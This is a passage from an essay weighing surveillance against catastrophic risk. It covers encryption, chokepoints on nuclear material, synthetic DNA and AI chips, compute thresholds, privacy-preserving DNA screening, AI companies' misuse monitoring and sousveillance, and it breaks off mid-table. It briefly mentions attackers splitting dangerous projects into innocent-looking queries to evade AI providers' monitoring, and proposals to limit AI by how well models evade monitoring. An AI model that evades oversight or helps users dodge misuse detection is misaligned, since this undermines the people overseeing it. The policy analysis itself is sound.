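Software that hides a dissident from the secret police hides a plotter equally well, and if no defence can withstand the plotter's attack, even one hidden plot may be unacceptable. Decentralists can reply that encryption methods are public, so a determined plotter would use strong encryption even if it were illegal, and that someone who works alone may send no messages worth reading. Both replies are true of careful attackers, but most of the attackers in Binder's record were not very skilled, and encryption that is switched on by default protects careless people too.

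Private AI makes the problem harder, because no company sees what people ask a model on their own laptop. Laptop models are weaker, but Buterin also wants people to be able to use the strongest remote models without the company knowing who they are or which requests came from the same person. The company could still refuse an openly dangerous request, but an attacker could split a project into many innocent-looking questions that the company could not connect. Buterin's proposal includes a financial penalty for abuse, which might deter spammers but would hardly deter the apocalyptic residual.

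How much encryption reduces safety depends on how often people attempt such attacks. Suppose the police would stop 95 per cent of attempts if they could read messages with a warrant, and 90 per cent if they could not. With one attempt a century, the chance of a catastrophe in that century would be about 5 per cent with access and 10 per cent without. That would be a large loss of safety in exchange for privacy. With one attempt a year, about five attacks would succeed over the century with access and about ten without, so access would not save a civilization that cannot survive even one.

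Lawful access therefore matters most against a weapon that is devastating but hard enough to make that few people try. Privacy advocates should admit that encryption could lead to deaths from such a weapon. The gap between 95 and 90 per cent is only an assumption. It would be smaller for a weapon that requires rare materials or a large workshop, because the police could look for these as well as messages.

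## Can control of materials, equipment and computing power replace watching people?

A government that controls something every attacker needs can leave most people's homes and messages alone. A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or supplier of this kind. In the formula N × p × q × (1 − r), it mainly lowers N, the number of people able to attack, and anyone who tries to get past it may give the police a lead. It works best under five conditions:

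1. Attackers cannot do without the item.
2. Few people already have it.
3. Few suppliers make it.
4. Attackers cannot easily use something else instead.
5. Inspectors can detect people making, moving or using it.

The easy bomb that Bostrom imagines meets the first condition but not the next two, since most households already own glass, metal and a battery. Real technologies vary:

| Condition | Nuclear bomb material | Synthetic DNA | Advanced AI chips |
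|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes | For some engineered pathogens | For training the leading models |
| Scarce | Yes | No: laboratories order it every day | Partly: expensive, but millions exist |
| Few suppliers | Yes, mostly states | No: many companies, and machines in laboratories | Yes |
| Hard to replace | Yes | Partly | Less so each year, as training becomes more efficient |
| Detectable | Usually, at the plants that make it | Only if someone checks the orders | In large data centres |

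### Nuclear material

Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, but only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon normally uses about 90 per cent. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the heavier isotope that makes up nearly all the rest, so engineers have to separate them by a tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. A state using early centrifuges would need to run five or six thousand of them for a year to get enough for one bomb. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor and a plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel. Either way, the work takes a large site, specialised parts and many employees.

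The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert material from civilian use. Operators keep accounts, much as a warehouse does, and inspectors compare them with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 515 kg, they must decide whether someone took 5 kg or the measurements were slightly wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

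Accounts alone are therefore not enough at large plants. Inspectors also seal containers, install cameras that would record anyone moving them, and visit at short notice. These cameras film a storage hall, so they hardly reduce the public's privacy.

Inspectors can miss a plant that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites it had already opened to inspection. The IAEA then gained wider rights in states that agreed to them, including the right to visit undeclared sites and swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. But states can withdraw cooperation. Iran restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. In the following months, the IAEA could not verify where about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was.

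Some suppliers also evade the controls. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until it was exposed in 2004. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation, but many governments never wanted a bomb, so the controls don't explain all of the difference. They have worked best against private groups, which cannot build an enrichment plant and have to steal or buy nuclear material.

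### Synthetic DNA

Biologists send a company a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post. A company that screens its orders verifies that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible use for the DNA, and uses software to compare the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff ask why the customer needs the sequence. Customers can pass DNA on, so the US health department's guidance, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and recording each transfer.

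Until recently, American suppliers screened largely by choice. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
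- Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can also count against the researcher's institution.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier. This is a serious gap, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Many suppliers may screen all their customers, but one that serves only private buyers saves money by not screening. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and subject each one to simulated attacks (Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American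 biotech*). In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

The British government's guidance of October 2024 asks suppliers to screen both orders and customers but does not require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make checks compulsory in the EU, but it cannot become law until the Parliament and the Council agree on it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of anyone who sells there.

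Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, undermine the condition that there be few suppliers. The American policy lets laboratories own them, but new ones must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. The policy does not cover machines already in laboratories. It only encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

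The experts in that article welcome the policy but see limits. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects it to make misuse harder, though he finds some key wording vague. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that biologists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

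Partial screening can still deter people if they don't know which suppliers would miss a dangerous order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, 72 per cent of suppliers would catch it. Someone who chose a supplier at random would face a 72 per cent risk of being detected at the first attempt, but someone who knew which suppliers were careless would face almost none. Monrad and colleagues therefore want regulators and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers might let an order through.

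### AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A large data centre needs as much electricity as a town, which makes it hard to hide.

The United States has used this concentration against China. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules also cover many foreign factories because they use American technology. In December 2025 President Trump relaxed the policy, saying that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which the rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

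Smugglers also evade the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

Location verification could expose some of this smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it, signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 1,200 km in 4 milliseconds, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within that time is at most 600 km away and can't be in mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem further away, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as the key stays inside the chip. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating chips. The method does not reveal who is using a chip or for what, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without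 moving any of them.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

In *d/acc*, Buterin objects that export controls rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side". If liability rules proved too weak to make AI safe, he would prefer a limit that applies to everyone. Each new industrial AI chip would contain a component that stopped it running unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The bodies could stop signing if they saw signs that AI was about to cause a catastrophe. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, because he thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

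The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all the others. A government could not exempt its army or switch off a critic's computers. The chips might also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Consumer devices would not need the component, and Buterin expects the nuisance of getting weekly signatures to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

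Older chips without the lock would delay its usefulness. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new industrial chip had the lock, unlocked chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years and a sixteenth after four. A 90 per cent cut in computing power would become possible only during the fourth year, and a 99 per cent cut during the seventh.

Requiring all three signatures also lets any one of the bodies stop the world's AI, deliberately or by accident. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of accidentally failing to sign in a given week, the chance of at least one shutdown would be about 14 per cent a year. Hospitals and banks that depended on AI would all lose it at the same moment. Requiring only two of the three signatures would nearly eliminate such accidents, but two bodies would then have to agree to pause AI in an emergency.

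### How quickly does a limit on computing power wear out?

Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 from 2022.

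| Time from now | Operations needed | Chips needed to train it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| Four years | 7.7 × 10²² | 25 |

Inspectors can find 32,000 chips in one place without watching anybody's home, but 25 would fit in a few cabinets in an ordinary office. To keep controlling the same capability, a government would have to inspect more and smaller sites every year, until it was monitoring much of the population. Buterin similarly expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, so he regards the pause as a way to gain time for better defences.

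The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to measure the effect of extra computing in only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. If the rate were threefold, the capability would still need about 400 chips after four years. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, which would slow the decline in the number of chips needed as that number gets smaller. But the decline could also be faster, because the estimate leaves out both better chips and models trained on a stronger model's output, which can be a cheaper way to reach the same capability.

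Regulators may have started with too high a threshold for training compute. California's law on frontier AI sets it at 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than this to train, including some that set new records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

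IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, although its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower figure to cover more of the company's own models. If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of it.

Within a day of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new training methods, assuming that inspectors were watching every data centre large enough to use them. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of Anthropic's models but perhaps not the strongest, and that a limit could still work if the most dangerous abilities need more computing than the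 covered models use. This is a fair defence of chip controls for now, but the amount of computing those abilities need can still fall.

Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so chip controls can keep a rival state behind even as both states improve. That lead matters less against a lone attacker, who is not competing with anyone. Controls on training also do nothing about a finished model that anyone can download.

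Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wants limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic proposes basing these limits on what models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the research they carry out. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Such limits would not become outdated as training became cheaper, but evaluators would have to know which companies to visit, and a small, secret developer would not volunteer for evaluation.

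### Who controls the chokepoint?

For most people, rules for suppliers are much less intrusive than a freedom tag. Someone who never orders DNA or runs a data centre would hardly notice them. A supplier can also challenge an unfair decision in court, which few people under secret surveillance can do. Researchers do give up some privacy, because eight years of orders can reveal what a laboratory is working on.

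The danger is that whoever controls a necessary item can demand other things in return for it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in 2019, and showed how states exploit their control of financial and communications networks. States can exploit control of chips and minerals in the same way. Washington demanded a share of Nvidia's revenue in return for allowing exports of the H200 chip, though the payment does nothing to make the chip safer. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which many electronics factories need, and suspended them weeks later as part of a trade truce.

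Inspectors can abuse their access too. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Such a case gives governments a reason to refuse inspectors even if they have no weapons to hide.

Major American DNA suppliers support a law that would cover the whole market, which is in their interest because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. But Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large supplier could press for checks so expensive that small rivals would have to close. That would leave fewer companies to inspect, but it would also give the remaining ones more power over which research goes ahead.

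Buterin's scheme avoids favouritism because its signatures apply to every chip, but DNA screening must treat customers differently. A university studying a dangerous virus needs material that a stranger should not get. Someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a government could use that decision against a laboratory whose findings embarrassed it.

The power to control chips is still far narrower than the power to watch everybody. A government that misuses chip controls can cripple a company or hold back a country, but the controls don't let it read a dissident's diary or find out who plans to vote against it. The targets can also look for another supplier. American export controls have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and if China succeeds, the United States will lose its leverage and much of its ability to stop a dangerous project.

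## Can monitoring be confined to specific dangerous activities?

Controls on suppliers avoid the need to monitor most people's homes, but someone still has to inspect the orders, which can reveal a laboratory's secrets. "Structured transparency" means designing an information system so that each party learns only what an agreed purpose requires. It works well for DNA orders, because the inspectors know what they are looking for, but much less well for conversations with AI models.

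### Checking without seeing everything

A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag contains no explosives without revealing what else is in it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use this example and divide the general problem into five parts:

- **Input privacy** lets people process information they cannot see. A postal worker delivers a sealed letter without reading it.
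- **Output privacy** stops people from working backwards from a result to private details. If an office of two people published its average salary, each could calculate what the other earns.
- **Input verification** shows that information comes from a trustworthy source, as a signature does.
- **Output verification** shows that somebody processed the information correctly. Observers at a recount do this for an election.
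- **Flow governance** settles who may change how the information is used. A safe-deposit box that needs two keys prevents either keyholder from opening it alone.

With ordinary documents, these aims often conflict. A bouncer checking a customer's age also sees the name and address on the driving licence. An auditor looking for fraud has to read the accounts, and could then misuse them. Cryptography can remove some of these conflicts. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, the customer could prove that they are over 18 without showing the licence. The auditor could run an agreed test on encrypted accounts and see only the result.

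Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of the paper, argued in a 2018 talk that technology could therefore increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. The dog supports his argument, since it is quicker and less intrusive than an officer who opens every suitcase. But dogs can learn to recognise explosives because explosives have a characteristic smell, and no comparable sign identifies everyone who is planning an attack.

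Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before a standby surveillance system can run, which is a form of flow governance. Cryptographers can enforce this rule by splitting a key among the parties. An official who wanted to break the rule would then need the other parties to keep quiet and would also need their shares of the key.

### Screening DNA without revealing the order

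Companies that screen DNA orders have to protect both their customers' orders, which may be commercially valuable, and the complete list of dangerous sequences, which could help an attacker. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system designed to keep both hidden.

Scrambling the order and the list in the same way and comparing the results would not be enough. The system compares short pieces of DNA, so anyone who knew the scrambling method could apply it to every possible piece and look up the answers. SecureDNA therefore scrambles them with a secret key that neither the DNA company nor the database operator has:

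1. Scientists scramble pieces of known hazards with the help of separate computers, called keyservers, that hold the key. The database stores only the scrambled versions.
2. When an order arrives, software at the DNA company cuts it into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
3. The keyservers apply the key to the disguised pieces and send them back.
4. The company's software removes the disguise. The pieces are now scrambled in the same way as the hazards, and the software sends them to the database.
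5. The database reports any matches and returns a signed, dated certificate that the check took place.

To see how the disguise works with ordinary numbers, suppose a piece of DNA is represented by 4, the company's random number is 3 and the secret key is 5. The company sends the keyserver 4³, or 64. The keyserver cannot tell whether this began as 4³, 8² or 2⁶. It returns 64⁵, which is 1,073,741,824, and the company takes the cube root to get 1,024. That is 4⁵, the original piece scrambled with the key. The real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which the company cannot work out the key from the answer.

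Anyone who stole the key could unscramble everything, so the designers split it among several keyservers. In their example, any three of five keyservers can do the scrambling together, and a thief who broke into two would learn nothing about the key. The keyservers also replace their shares of the key regularly, for instance every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements.

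| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, and whether it matches a hazard | The rest of the hazard list |
| Keyserver operators | How many pieces someone is checking | The order and the hazards |
| Database operator | The order's length, which scrambled entries it matches, and possibly whether it overlaps with another customer's order | The DNA sequence ordered, and what the entries stand for |
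| Scientists who add hazards | Their own entries | Customers' orders and, if the system is set up that way, other scientists' entries |

The DNA company still sees the order because it has to make the DNA. A laboratory with a benchtop machine makes its own DNA, so no outsider needs to see the sequence. Keeping the list secret mattered less in the version that Baum and colleagues tested, because every hazard on that list was already public.

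In a test on more than 67 million letters of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China, SecureDNA passed over 99 per cent of the sequences, and every one it refused was closely related to a listed hazard. It would refuse an estimated fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide at first. The freedom tag in the earlier example would raise 8 million false alarms a day. The difference is so large because SecureDNA only has to identify an object, while the tag's software would have to infer a person's intentions.

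Vaccine researchers also need DNA that matches a hazard, so a match does not show that the customer is dangerous. These researchers can obtain a certificate that lets them order the hazards their laboratory is permitted to work with. The SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland authorises national authorities, which authorise local safety officers, who approve each laboratory. When a laboratory uses its certificate to order a public hazard, the system notifies the laboratory's head, its safety officer and its institution's lawyers, which would make it harder for a rogue researcher to order one in secret.

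The software cannot screen orders placed with suppliers that refuse to use it, so governments are considering legal duties to screen. Baum and colleagues also expect AI tools that design new proteins to gradually make the method less effective, because no list can include every dangerous sequence that such tools might produce. They suggest keeping scrambled records of past orders and giving the old keys to trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search the records for a hazard that nobody had recognised when the order was placed. This would not prevent the first attack, but it might identify the attacker and prevent a second.

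### How AI companies look for misuse

An AI company's model has to process questions unencrypted, because encrypted computation is still too slow for large models. The company can therefore scan everything users send. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, and trained staff review the conversations and accounts that the systems flag. When OpenAI takes action, for example by banning someone, it usually involves only the user, who can appeal. If a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

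This limits what human reviewers see, but not what the company collects. It also depends on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account, and its staff banned the user for violating its policy on violence but did not call the police. In February 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" when they reviewed the account. The company discovered only after the attack that the user had opened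 a second account.

OpenAI has since widened its criteria. In 2025, it wrote that it might report "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. O'Leary said that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported, and that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. The company had begun these changes before the attack, but promised more after meeting Canadian ministers, who, according to The Logic, had threatened legislation.

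In the third quarter of 2026 it made more than 200 reports to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose which countries were involved, how many people were arrested or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If ChatGPT has a billion users, 200 reports a quarter is about 0.8 per million users a year. That is close to Bostrom's guess about the size of the apocalyptic residual, but the cases that have become public are of a different kind:

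- A Florida man told ChatGPT repeatedly that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).
- Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI reported that he had discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. Rijo adds that he denies guilt, and that his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.
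- A woman in Florida faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported what she had told its model Claude about her violent ideas, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.

These people wrote their thoughts down in plain language. Their cases show that scanning can lead police to someone who does that, but they are poor evidence of whether it would find a careful plotter who asks only technical questions.

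The public also cannot tell how many reports were mistaken. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes that the law require companies to report clear threats, and that an independent body of experts decide the difficult cases. It concedes that a reporting duty might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent. An outside body would at least have less reason than a company to stay silent or report too much to protect its own reputation.

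### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic's Clio comes closer to structured transparency. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still reveals something private. Staff see only the descriptions that remain.

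Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test with nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio sorted 94 per cent into the right category, and an audit of 5,000 real ones found no private information in the final descriptions. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts writing spam, which was hard to spot from any single conversation.

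Tamkin and colleagues accept that these layers don't mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from such summaries. The more important limit here is that Clio discards small groups to protect privacy. It can reveal a new kind of misuse by hundreds of accounts, but it would normally miss a single person planning an attack. To find that person, the company still has to scan individual conversations, although Clio can help it discover what its scanners have been missing.

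Companies can also restrict dangerous abilities to people they have identified. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its advanced models in their own software. A similar check could let a virologist get answers that a model refuses to everyone else, but it would create a register of people doing sensitive work, which would be a target for theft. Zero-knowledge proofs could let the virologist show that she belongs to an approved laboratory without giving her name. But if the company could not link her requests, it could not detect a dangerous project split into innocent-looking questions. One compromise is to give each user a permanent pseudonym. The company could then link all of a user's requests, and an independent body would reveal the user's name only if it found good evidence of a threat.

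None of this monitoring works for an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, so monitoring closed models is most useful while they are much more capable than open ones.

### Watching for the pathogen

Public health officials can look for a disease without trying to find the person who released it. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in sewage from a treatment works that serves about 4 million people in London. Nobody had been paralysed, but officials offered a booster vaccine to children aged one to nine across the city, without needing to know who carried the virus.

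This kind of monitoring gives people more time to respond to an attack but does not stop it, and it works equally well for laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. Suppose doctors would recognise a new disease in a city after 40,000 infections, and sewage tests would reveal it after 4,000. The tests would give about 17 days' extra warning if infections doubled every five days, but only seven if they grew fivefold in that time.

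Monitoring for a specific danger may still require defining it in advance. Since 2003 the American BioWatch programme has collected air samples in more than 30 cities and tested them for a short list of germs that terrorists might use. By 2014 it had raised more than 100 alarms, none of which came from an attack. Many probably came from harmless relatives of the listed germs that live in soil. A newer method sequences all the genetic material in a sewage sample, so it can detect a pathogen that isn't on any list, such as one that has begun to grow more common each week. It costs more, and it can easily miss a rare pathogen among all the other genetic material.

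How much sewage testing intrudes on privacy depends on how many people share a sample. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the Covid virus in the sewage of one student residence, tested all 311 people there and found two who were infected without symptoms. That was a sensible use, but the same method could reveal what the residents of a single house eat, drink or inject. Australia's criminal intelligence agency already tests sewage for illegal drugs, though it samples whole communities.

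### When the purpose changes

Function creep, the spread of a monitoring system from its original purpose to others, can happen even if the system's engineers took privacy seriously. Singapore launched its Covid app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones that came near each other exchanged encrypted codes and stored them for 25 days. The health ministry could decode them only after a user tested positive and uploaded them. In June 2020 the minister responsible promised that the data was only for contact tracing.

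In January 2021 the government told Parliament that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations, under a general law that predated the app. The police had already done so in a murder case. By then almost 80 per cent of residents were using the app or a small device that did the same job. After public criticism, Parliament passed a law in February that limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. Throughout, the encryption kept out strangers as designed, but the government could decide who else could ask for the contents.

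Better design could have made this harder. Apple and Google built a rival system in which each phone checked for itself whether it had been near an infected person, so no ministry held a key that police could demand to decode a user's contacts. But a government can order a different design, or refuse to use one that gives it no access to the data.

Governments also seek stored conversations with AI models. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. Part of the increase may reflect a growing number of users, and the totals do not show what investigators were looking for. The requests required no new surveillance system because OpenAI already had the conversations.

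Whoever defines danger can also widen the definition. Trask and colleagues warn that a system can enforce an ideal flow of information perfectly and still leave open the question "ideal for whom?" Keeping the list of dangers secret makes this worse, because it prevents the public from noticing an improper entry as well as preventing attackers from studying the list. A tyrant would gain little by adding a harmless gene to SecureDNA's database, but would find a hidden list of forbidden topics on an AI service much more tempting. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each new entry would help in ordinary times, but after a terrible attack they might all agree to the same excessive change.

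Narrow monitoring also works only if somebody can describe the danger. Once scientists recognise a new pathogen, they can add it to a screening list far sooner than a government could build the Panopticon. A screening list would not help against Bostrom's easy bomb, because no order or laboratory sample would distinguish the bomb-maker from anyone else.

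## Would it help if citizens could watch the watchers?

The courts and inspectors that check a monitoring system usually belong to the same state that runs it. Two proposals would give the public a larger role in this oversight. One has citizens record officials, and the other gives everyone access to the officials' cameras. Both aim to prevent abuse of power. Whether they would also help stop someone from building a weapon at home is a separate question.

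### Recording from below and cameras for everyone

Steve Mann, a pioneer of wearable computers at the University of Toronto, coined the word "sousveillance" in 1998 for watching from below, as Bollier recounts in *Sousveillance as a Response to Surveillance*. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) describes using wearable devices to record in places where an organisation was already recording everyone else. When the devices were visible, the frontline staff who did the watching often put on a performance. Such staff seldom decide where the cameras go, and it is easier to record a shop's security guard than the managers who gave the orders.

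In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin imagines two cities with a camera on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters, and an officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows strangers are watching. Brin thinks people must choose between these cities because cameras are becoming too small and cheap for any law to keep out. He thinks a ban would leave them in the hands of the government, the rich and some criminals.

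He was right about the cameras. But most people today carry a camera and have no access to the ones the police control, so neither city quite exists yet.

### Does equal access make people equal?

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objects that information is more useful to someone who already has power. His *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) gives the example of a police officer who asks to see a citizen's identity card. The officer can then search databases, open a file or put the citizen on a watch list. If the citizen asks to see the officer's card in return, he learns a name but can do very little with it.

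Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent applied to information. Suppose a citizen has an exponent of 1 and a police force an exponent of 2. If each has 10 units of information, the value is 10 to the citizen and 100 to the police. If openness doubles each side's information to 20 units, the values are 20 and 400. The information is now worth 20 times as much to the police as to the citizen, up from 10 times. He concludes that governments should be open and that ordinary people should not have to be.

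Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that citizens can gain more power from information by joining together. Campaign groups, unions and regulators already use information against institutions far stronger than any of their members. He also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, since the powerful would probably write the definition and exploit its exceptions.

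Schneier and Brin agree about more than this exchange implies. Schneier describes a 17-year-old who was arrested over a shooting in New York in 2005 and secretly recorded his questioning on a music player. The detective swore that no questioning had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the suspect seven years instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury. Both writers approve of recordings like this one. The recording also supports Schneier's point about power, because it mattered only once a court was willing to act on it.

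Brin (2015), in *what elites do to us is more important*, challenges his critics to name any society that has reliably kept its elites from watching citizens. The secret ballot is a good answer, since it stops even governments from learning how individuals vote. But voting is a single act in a controlled place, so it is much easier to keep secret than a person's movements through a city.

Exposure can also fail when nobody cares enough to respond. McCluskey's *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* gives the example of campaign contributions that reward politicians for sugar import quotas. The contributions are public, but each consumer loses too little from the quotas to change their vote. A government that abused its surveillance of a small, unpopular group might be equally safe from public anger.

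In his 2025 privacy essay, Buterin explains why he thinks earlier hopes for mutual transparency faded. McDonald reports that he attributes those hopes to two assumptions. The first was that the leaders of global politics would be generally well-intentioned and sane, and the second was that culture would keep growing more tolerant, so people would not need to fear their peers' judgement. Buterin writes that people in no major country now broadly agree that the first is true, and that tolerance has been falling.

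Brin could reply that bad leaders are a reason to watch governments more closely. That is a fair answer to the first point, at least where courts and elections still work. It does not answer the second, because intolerant neighbours can use the cameras in Brin's open city too.

### What police cameras have changed

The best evidence on whether recording changes officials' behaviour comes from police body cameras. An early 2012 trial in Rialto, California, raised hopes because shifts without cameras had about twice as many uses of force as shifts with them, but Rialto had only 54 frontline officers.

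*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) reports a much larger trial in Washington, DC. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned 2,224 officers to work with or without cameras. The effects on use of force, complaints and court outcomes were very small and not statistically significant. The trial could have missed an effect if officers without cameras behaved better around colleagues who had them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect* explains. The trial also counted only the force that officers reported.

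Two reviews have since pooled the research:

| Review | Studies | Change in use of force | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
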